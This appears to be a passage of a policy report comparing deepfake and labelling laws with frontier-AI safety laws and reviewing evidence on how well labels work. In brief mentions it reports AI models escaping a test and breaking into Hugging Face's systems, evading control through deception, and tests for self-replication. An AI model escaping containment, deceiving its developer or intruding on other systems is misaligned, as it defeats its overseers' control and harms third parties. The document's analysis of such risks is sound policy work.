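The order's section on synthetic content continues earlier policy on deepfakes. It covers provenance, detection and sexual images of real people, and it assigns part of the work to NIST, which already had a role under the 2020 act on manipulated media.

The reporting duty has other sources. The order gives three examples of what makes a model dual-use, none of which involves a fake recording: the model might help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

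The computation threshold came from research on scaling. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that researchers had found that models improved predictably as developers used more computation and data. A government could therefore roughly estimate a model's capabilities before developers trained it. It could also find the developers, because they needed scarce chips that few companies could afford. The United States had been restricting exports of those chips to China since 2022.

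The biological parts of the order built on an older effort to screen orders for synthetic DNA, on which the federal government had issued guidance in 2010. Tests for dangerous capabilities were newer, but they too had begun before the order. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. (It was ineffective at both.)

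Concern about deepfakes helped create the political demand for AI rules in 2023, and officials addressed it alongside other concerns in one document. There is good evidence that this concern influenced the agenda, but not that anyone designed the reporting duty with a deepfake law in mind.

### How the wording reached the EU

The EU is a harder case because its deepfake rule did come first. The 2021 draft of the AI Act included that rule but had no special rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an article on "foundation models" that joined the two subjects. It would have required providers of generative models to meet one of the draft's transparency duties and to build in safeguards against illegal output. In the final negotiations, negotiators separated the two subjects again, putting the labelling duties in article 50 and the duties on general-purpose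 models in their own chapter.

Recital 110 of the final AI Act is unusually strong evidence that much of that chapter's thinking can be traced to the White House's voluntary commitments on testing. Those commitments mentioned the capacity of models "to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". The G7 code of conduct of October 2023 repeated the phrase with small changes and added the risk of models training other models. Recital 110 follows the G7 version almost word for word, including the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", and credits "international approaches" for the list of risks.

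The G7 list and recital 110 also mention disinformation, so the older worry survived as one risk among many. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models specifies four risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation". The last is the closest to the concerns of 2019, but it is about changing the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, whether or not anyone fakes a recording.

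### The EU's duties on models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it considers the model equally capable.

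The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

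Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited staff a clear cut-off. He also complained that nobody could tell which models counted as general-purpose, and asked whether GPT-3 or GPT-2 would. The Commission answered in July 2025 and again used computation, setting an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23, is above that threshold, and GPT-2 is far below it.

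### California's veto and its second attempt

In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation that caused harm.

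Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to the bill's broad drafting and its failure to match the rules to the risk. In his veto message, Newsom also argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones, so a law for the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

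Newsom then convened a group of experts. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) credits their recommendations for the main provisions of SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The act kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

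Those companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that summarises those assessments. Every developer above the computation threshold must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn about serious risks. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the threshold for a catastrophe as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damage of $1 billion.

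### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, their version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to SB 53. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less than SB 53 allows, and assigns oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that the accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes as based on SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

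South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is especially relevant to the path dependence claim because it contains both transparency and safety duties. Article 31 requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI, to label its output, and to make the notice clear when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

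Articles 31 and 32 resemble different foreign laws. Article 31 lets an artistic work carry its notice in a way that does not hinder people's enjoyment of the work, almost exactly as article 50 of the EU act does. South Korea's own election law, amended in 2023, already required labels on campaign deepfakes and banned them altogether in the last 90 days before a vote. For article 32, the government set the computation threshold by decree at 10^26, the American figure, and added conditions about the system's technology and risks.

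| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Regulator | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model chapter | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since August |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown, audits, no unreasonably dangerous release | Attorney general; new state board | 10% of computation cost, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
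| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | Publish framework and model reports; report incidents | Emergency office; attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
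| South Korea's AI Basic Act, article 32 | 10^26 operations and further conditions | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force; grace period for fines |

The Korean fine is tiny for the companies concerned. A developer that neglects its safety duty under article 32 can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem, whereas a company that fails to tell users about its generative AI can be fined without such an order. South Korea therefore enforces the notice duty more directly than the safety duty, although both are in the same act.

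### Drafters and definitions

The deepfake laws in California and New York share almost no wording with those states' frontier laws. California's AB 730 defines a kind of recording by what a reasonable person would believe about it, while its SB 53 defines a model by the number of operations used to train it and a catastrophe by the number of victims or the cost of the damage. A convincing fake of a candidate could change an election without meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires deaths, injuries or property damage caused in certain ways, such as by weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control.

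The legislators were mostly different too. Marc Berman sponsored California's 2019 laws, and the actors' union supported the one on sexual deepfakes. Wiener's allies on SB 1047 included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. SB 53 comes directly after SB 942, the watermarking law, in California's business code, but it is a separate chapter and doesn't build on SB 942.

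The connection is closer in New York, where Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, introduced the Stop Deepfakes Act in the same session to require provenance data in synthetic media. A shared drafter might be evidence that the duties on frontier models grew out of deepfake rules. But Bores wrote separate bills with different duties, which suggests he saw deepfakes and frontier models as different problems.

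Lawmakers mostly copy from laws on the same subject. *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's survey, puts state bills on frontier models, watermarks and deepfakes in three separate classes. It reports that Washington and other states modelled watermarking bills on California's, while Florida and Texas modelled deepfake laws on the federal Take It Down Act. State frontier laws likewise took their text from other frontier laws. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, of a privacy professionals' association, observe that state AI bills in 2025 typically addressed only one or two kinds of harm each, which makes borrowing across subjects less likely.

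### A habit of disclosure?

The deepfake laws might still have influenced frontier law indirectly, by leading legislators to prefer disclosure to prohibition. AB 730 let people publish a manipulated video if they labelled it. SB 53 similarly lets a company release a risky model if the company publishes the documents it requires. Brookings describes SB 53 as choosing transparency over "control or capability restrictions".

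However, viewers learn about only one video from a label, while officials, researchers and competitors can see from a safety framework how a company makes decisions. The attorney general can also sue if the company then breaks its own published rules. The fact that both are forms of disclosure does not show that one led to the other, any more than it does for food labels and stock market filings.

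The duties also have a well-documented explanation that doesn't depend on deepfakes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Newsom's experts gave an argument for the change, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) restates. They argued that AI develops so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed. They concluded that companies should disclose their practices, and that governments should check them and use the evidence to write better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

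Industry pressure is another explanation. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the bill's supporters gave up safety and liability provisions. The experts' reasoning and the lobbying may both have mattered, since companies that oppose liability can cite experts who recommend transparency. Either way, the relevant history begins with SB 1047 in 2024.

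Events in the summer of 2026 have already weakened the preference for disclosure. OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply. This is probably because breaking into another company's servers need not meet the law's definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

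OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). By November his office was announcing next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If binding standards follow, disclosure will have been California's main approach for only about a year, which would suggest that it was not a deep habit inherited from 2019.

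### Free speech and xAI's lawsuit

Fear of First Amendment challenges may also have shaped the duties on frontier models. Judges have blocked several election deepfake laws as restrictions on speech, so legislators may have learned to require disclosure instead of banning content.

The difficulty is that free speech doctrine gives them little reason to draw that lesson for frontier models. An order to test a model for help with biological weapons, or to keep its weights secure, mainly regulates conduct. A duty to publish a risk assessment compels a company to speak. Fear of the First Amendment should therefore have pushed legislators towards safety requirements and away from publication. (A ban on releasing a model's weights would be less clear, because courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.)

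In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled for X Corp. against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The ruling showed that disclosure laws could also be vulnerable in court. Legislators still passed SB 53 a year later, and Newsom's veto of SB 1047 does not mention free speech, so the idea that the deepfake rulings shaped SB 53 remains conjecture.

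The rulings could still affect whether frontier disclosure laws survive, and xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 is the first important test. That 2024 law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary might give an illustrator the source of a dataset and the period of collection, but need not list individual drawings.

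xAI argues that the law compels speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's defence that transparency serves "an important governmental interest". That phrase belongs to intermediate scrutiny, a test that is much easier for a state to pass than the strict scrutiny that defeated AB 2839.

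California has a better case against xAI than it had against the satirist Christopher Kohls, because a training data summary consists of facts about a commercial product, while Kohls was making a political joke. But a victory over xAI would not fully protect SB 53. A company's written estimate of how likely its model is to contribute to a disaster is partly opinion, and its lawyers could compare that estimate with the moderation policies in the X Corp. case. On the other hand, the state has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing illustrators about training data.

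### Federal pre-emption

Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, but the Senate removed the provision almost unanimously in July. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment.

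An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The federal government must win in court or persuade Congress to act, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the frontier statutes. In August 2026 KPMG still described the future of state AI laws as unclear, and suggested that similar state requirements could become a national standard in practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite federal opposition.

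The order directs officials to draft a bill on pre-emption but not to propose overriding lawful state measures on child safety. Laws against sexual deepfakes of children should therefore survive such a bill, while SB 53 has no such protection. SB 53 lets a developer report incidents under a federal scheme instead if California finds that scheme at least as strict, but this option would not protect the rest of the law from pre-emption.

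### A threshold from 2023

Frontier law has its own path dependence problem. The phrase "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" went from Biden's executive order into SB 1047 and then into SB 53 and New York's law, and South Korea adopted the same number. Caputo notes that the order's drafters meant the figure to be temporary, but it remained in use after the order ended.

Anthropic has now shown that the 10^26-operation threshold fits frontier models poorly. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that this count includes training done after pretraining. SB 53 also counts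 that training, so the company's count and the law's threshold are comparable. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

A common approximation is that pretraining takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than half of California's threshold but nearly five times the EU's.

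If Anthropic has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a framework. But the duties to publish a report on a new model and assess its catastrophic risks apply only if that model also exceeds the threshold. Anthropic could legally release a more capable model trained with fewer operations without doing either. It publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but SB 53 was supposed to make such reports a legal requirement. A competitor that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under the act.

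The gap will grow as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a dangerous ability that took 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. A model with that ability would then fall outside the American laws, though it would be no safer. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so at that rate it would continue to cover such models for about two years longer.

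Legislators had heard this objection before they passed SB 53. Newsom had raised it in his veto message, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that critics feared SB 1047's threshold would become obsolete as smaller models caught up. Caputo predicted the same weakness in early 2025, partly citing growing evidence that pretraining was running out of gains. That part of his reasoning proved wrong, as Kaplan's figures show Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still getting better at predicting text. Developers found ways to improve pretraining without as much extra computation as the drafters had assumed.

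States probably kept the 10^26 figure because others were already using it. They could have chosen a lower one, as the EU had. Each state that adopts 10^26 makes compliance simpler for companies that sell nationally, and makes it harder for other states to defend a different figure when critics object to a patchwork of laws. Pierson calls this increasing returns, and it is better evidence of path dependence than any link between frontier law and deepfakes.

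The threshold is easier to change in some places than others. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure without a new act, and the South Korean government can change its own by amending a decree. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

No better measure is obvious. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Testing for dangerous capabilities is more direct, but regulators can't use it to decide in advance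 which models need testing.

California legislators could build on SB 53's existing revenue test by requiring every company that develops general-purpose models and earns more than $500 million a year to assess each major release, however much computation it used. That would cover Anthropic's smaller models without adding duties for university laboratories, but it would not cover a young company with a powerful model and little revenue.

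## What has been measured about labels and watermarks

Labels have spread further than any other tool that lawmakers chose in 2019. China, the EU, India, South Korea and California now require some kind of mark on generated material. They adopted these rules with little evidence of how well labels work, and most of the useful studies date from 2025 and 2026.

A label can change what a viewer believes only if the company behind the generator marks the output, the mark survives until somebody posts the file, the platform reads the mark and shows a notice, and the viewer sees the notice and takes it into account. Some items drop out at every step, so the overall success rate can be low even when the rate for each step is fairly high.

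### Do generators mark their output?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the EU's marking duty applied. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they searched the files, the companies' documentation and any public code for marks.

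The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), but five of those marked only some of their images. Marking was much more common among larger providers, with eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marking their images, compared with only 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of those smaller apps used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers used an open watermarking library, yet the watermark was often missing from the apps' images. A developer's use of watermarking therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone who builds on its model will mark their images.

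Visible marks were rarer still. Nine systems put one on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. Only four systems, or 8%, applied a visible mark without offering users a way to remove it.

Large companies have since improved. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The earlier test of 50 included obscure phone apps, so the two results are not directly comparable. Repeating that test would be useful now that the EU's grace period for existing systems has ended.

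Text is harder for outsiders to check. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not require a shared test or an independent audit of companies' marks, so outsiders have to rely largely on what the companies report.

### Do the marks survive?

Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their 17 files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded the posts where they could and looked for the marks again. Most marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. Google's mark probably lasted because it is a watermark. TikTok consistently attached a new signed record to posts it had labelled, but the other platforms mostly did not.

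A platform that reads the mark before discarding it can still label the post. But if someone downloads the post and uploads it elsewhere, the file they upload may be unmarked. California's 2027 rule for platforms addresses this loss of the mark.

The researchers posted files straight from the generator, so the upload tests do not measure how often marks are lost to editing or deliberate removal before upload.

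### Do platforms show a label?

Three upload tests suggest that platforms' labelling improved rapidly from a low start. In autumn 2025 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes how Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items in March 2026. The table compares the March test with the one from September.

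| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | – | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |

The September rates come from 17 files per platform, except YouTube, which had eight. One file therefore changes a platform's rate by about 6 percentage points, or about 13 on YouTube. The two tests also used different generators. Instagram still seems to have improved. It labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March, and all five files from those three companies in September.

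Many of the failures occurred because platforms could not read the format of the metadata. According to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), by the news industry's standards body IPTC, Instagram in March seemed to read an ordinary metadata field but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn seemed to do the reverse. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

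In September, the four platforms labelled 4 of 11 uploads from two Chinese tools, Kling and HappyHorse, compared with 32 of 48 from the other tools. The Chinese tools' files had an "AIGC" tag in their metadata, probably the one that Chinese rules require. Kling accounts for most of the failures, so the evidence is weak, but a hidden label in one country's format is of little use on platforms that do not check for it.

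*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 platforms' policies from spring 2025 and found that only nine platforms said they detected signatures or metadata attached to generated files.

Fresh uploads are also an easy case. To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 in August 2026, mostly by searching for terms tied to public risks, such as "war" and "migrants". Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500. Among the 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches, they identified 43 deepfakes in the EU's broad sense, and only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

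With 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. It may well be towards the lower end, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of generation. They would have missed the most convincing fakes, and the platforms probably would have too.

Some labels are also hard to find. In the full collection, all labels on TikTok and X appeared directly on the post, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

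None of these rates should be applied to Douyin or Weibo, which have a legal duty to check metadata and may do considerably better.

### Do viewers notice?

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article about protests in California. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line beneath giving the source. The researchers then asked whether the image was AI-generated.

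Of those who saw the AI image with its label, 51.6% said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it without the label. Viewers did about as badly with the real photograph, which 47.2% of those who saw it without a credit took for AI.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people noticed the label. Suppose everyone who noticed it answered yes, and everyone else answered like the group without a label. If *n* is the share who noticed, then 45.8 + 54.2*n* = 51.6, so *n* is about 11%. The true figure may be higher, because some people could have seen the label and forgotten it, or not believed it. The readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they were not careless.

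A label that is hard to miss does far better. In an American experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues told participants outright who had written a text. Of those told it was an AI model, 94.6% believed the label.

Most labels on social media probably fall between the two. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs, which differed in colour, position, tone and detail, on 911 people. All ten led people to think the content was AI-made or edited, but people trusted some designs more than others. However, the study asked people to evaluate the content, which they don't usually do when scrolling through a feed.

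### From a thousand images to a noticed label

Multiplying the rates gives a rough estimate of how many generated items reach a viewer who notices a label. The table does this for 1,000 realistic AI images and videos, using favourable and cautious inputs.

| Step | Favourable rate | Items left | Cautious rate | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator marks the file | 88% (15 of 17 files, 2026) | 880 | 38% (19 of 50 systems, 2025) | 380 |
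| Mark survives until upload | 100% (assumption) | 880 | 50% (assumption) | 190 |
| Platform labels the marked file | 65% | 572 | 65% | 124 |
| Label appears directly on the post | 86% | 492 | 86% | 106 |
| Viewer notices it | 95% (told outright) | 467 | 11% (line under a photograph) | 12 |

The 65% comes from the September upload test, after leaving out the two files without machine-readable marks. Platforms labelled 34 of the remaining 52 uploads. The 86% is a simple average of the four platforms.

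The result is between 1% and 47%, a range so wide that it mainly shows where the uncertainty is. Changing only the last step moves the result by a factor of almost nine, while changing the first two together moves it by a factor of less than five. Making labels harder to overlook might achieve more than making companies mark more files, which is what legislators have concentrated on.

A shorter calculation starts with the deepfakes that researchers found on the platforms, so it doesn't require the guess about survival. If 33% of them have a label, 86% of those labels are directly visible and 11% of viewers notice a visible label, about 3% of viewings involve a noticed label. If 95% of viewers notice, the figure is 27%.

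Both calculations treat the steps as independent, but the companies that mark their files most reliably may also be the ones whose marks platforms read best. The 38% figure gives equal weight to a tiny app and ChatGPT, so it understates the share of pictures with marks. The rates for noticing come from a news page and a survey, not from a social media feed.

### Do labels change what people believe?

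Labels somewhat affect what people believe, at least for pictures. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts for *Implied Authenticity Effect*, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, they labelled three of the six AI pictures. Participants then judged whether each event had really happened.

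The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the event by 0.09 (0.27 standard deviations) on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). This average includes participants who never noticed the label. The label "Misleading" had almost exactly the same effect.

Wording mattered more in an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which the German researchers use for comparison. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) adds that in the same research, labels about AI origin alone hardly affected whether people intended to engage with a post, while warnings about harm did more to discourage sharing. AB 730's notice used the word "manipulated". Many later laws require only a statement that AI made the content, which applies to far more material but may be a weaker warning.

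Labeling an argument as AI-written does not necessarily make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label therefore probably removed at most about a fifth of the effect.

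This result is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages and chose issues on which few people had firm views. Learning that a machine wrote a sound argument gives readers little reason to reject it, whereas a forged recording persuades viewers only if they believe the event took place.

Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, tested that case in three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each. They showed people deepfakes in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. The first two experiments used a one-minute clip of an invented local politician talking over drinks in a bar. Many participants who had been warned that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the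 warning.

Participants had little other information about the politician, who was fictional. Voters who have followed a real candidate for years might be less affected. But the finding is still a problem for laws like AB 730 that exempt labelled deepfakes. It also supports the choice in laws on sexual deepfakes not to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

### Do labels make unlabelled fakes more credible?

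The civil liberties coalition that opposed AB 730 in 2019 warned of "a false expectation that voters can trust images and videos" without a notice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues showed that when some false headlines had fact-checking warnings, people believed the others slightly more. The increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

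Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to look for the same effect with AI labels, and found a smaller one. Participants who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the direct effect. Most of that increase came from real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Ratings of unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. The study was too small to show that the two increases differ.

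If the difference is real, the objection is only partly right, because greater trust in genuine photographs is a benefit. News organisations could benefit from that trust, given how many people in Britain mistook an agency photograph for an AI-generated image.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the share of fakes that need labels before labelling lowers average belief in fakes. If the 0.011 figure is accurate and *c* is the share of fakes with a label, average belief in fakes changes by −0.091*c* + 0.011(1 − *c*), which is zero when *c* is about 11%. With the larger figure of 0.019 for all unlabelled pictures, the break-even point is about 17%. If 33% of deepfakes have labels and 86% of those labels are directly visible, *c* is 28%, which is above both break-even points. Labels at today's rates should therefore reduce belief in fakes slightly on average.

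However, an average gives every fake the same weight, regardless of how much harm it does. People with something to hide are the most likely to remove marks, so the unlabelled fakes that gain credibility may be the most dangerous ones. Lower belief in many harmless clips would not make up for that. The civil liberties groups made a similar point when they noted that AB 730 covered only a fraction of misleading media.

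In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images but made people more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. For example, an old photograph of a flood, reposted as if the flood had happened yesterday, needs no AI label and may look more trustworthy beside posts that have one. Labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with AI images. Lin and Zhang similarly found that disclosing AI authorship of text lowered the credibility of correct science posts among 433 readers.

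Höltervennhoff and colleagues note in the same study that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for news headlines labelled as AI-generated. Where the effect does occur, public information campaigns may not remove it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Positive labels may work better. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "verified" mark to some true headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning to mean that somebody had checked the headline. California's duty on camera makers, which starts in 2028, could supply a similar record for photographs, but this would help only if many genuine photographs had one and viewers could see it.

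### Uses that do not depend on persuading viewers

Defenders of labels can reply that labels help platforms as well as viewers. Platforms can use a hidden mark to recommend a post less, stop it from earning money or find copies of it, even if nobody reads a notice. They already act on synthetic media in ways that viewers do not see. Instagram tagged 9.31% of the moderation decisions it reported to the EU between January 2025 and September 2026 as concerning synthetic media, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, and almost all of those decisions removed or demoted the content. This shows that platforms have a use for marks, but the reports do not show how often a mark led to the decision or whether marks are effective.

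Labels and watermarks are also useful to investigators. A journalist who receives a suspicious picture has the time and motive to check it, so it doesn't matter in this case that few people notice labels in a feed. A positive result from a reliable detector can establish the picture's origin in minutes. EBU Spotlight (2026), from Europe's public broadcasters, describes several detection tools that large technology companies released last summer.

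The detection tools themselves need work, though. For *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026), Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six companies' detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator. A missed mark matters less if the journalist treats it as no evidence either way, but under deadline pressure some will take it as a sign that the picture is genuine.

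Labels have simpler benefits for honest users. Many people want to know what they are looking at and would like platforms to label all AI content, even if a label does not change their opinion. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, a policy brief on the persuasion experiment, also suggests that labels may help people choose what to read or watch. Labels protect honest creators from accusations of trying to pass off generated work as their own.

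In the British experiment, however, people who believed the news image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so distrust of the outlet may have come first for some readers. But if publishers expect disclosing AI images to lose them readers, they have a reason to leave the label off or make it small. A voluntary system would then lose some of its most honest participants, which is a better argument for a legal duty to label than any measured effect of labels on what viewers believe.

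## How the inherited tools fit the risks of more capable systems

Legislators in 2019 pictured someone making a fake recording and publishing it to an audience that believes it. Their laws applied at publication, by requiring a label, or afterwards, through a lawsuit, a prosecution or a removal order. This approach assumes that the harm comes from a piece of content, that a human publishes it, that it deceives an audience, and that intervening at publication or later is soon enough.

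Some early rules departed from these assumptions. Rules on sexual deepfakes addressed a harm that the woman shown suffers even if every viewer knows the deepfake is fake, and China often required a security assessment before launch. But the assumptions describe most of the early rules, and they fit some of the risks of late 2026 much better than others.

| Risk | What causes the harm | Published? | Is anyone deceived? | Closest inherited tool |
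|---|---|---|---|---|
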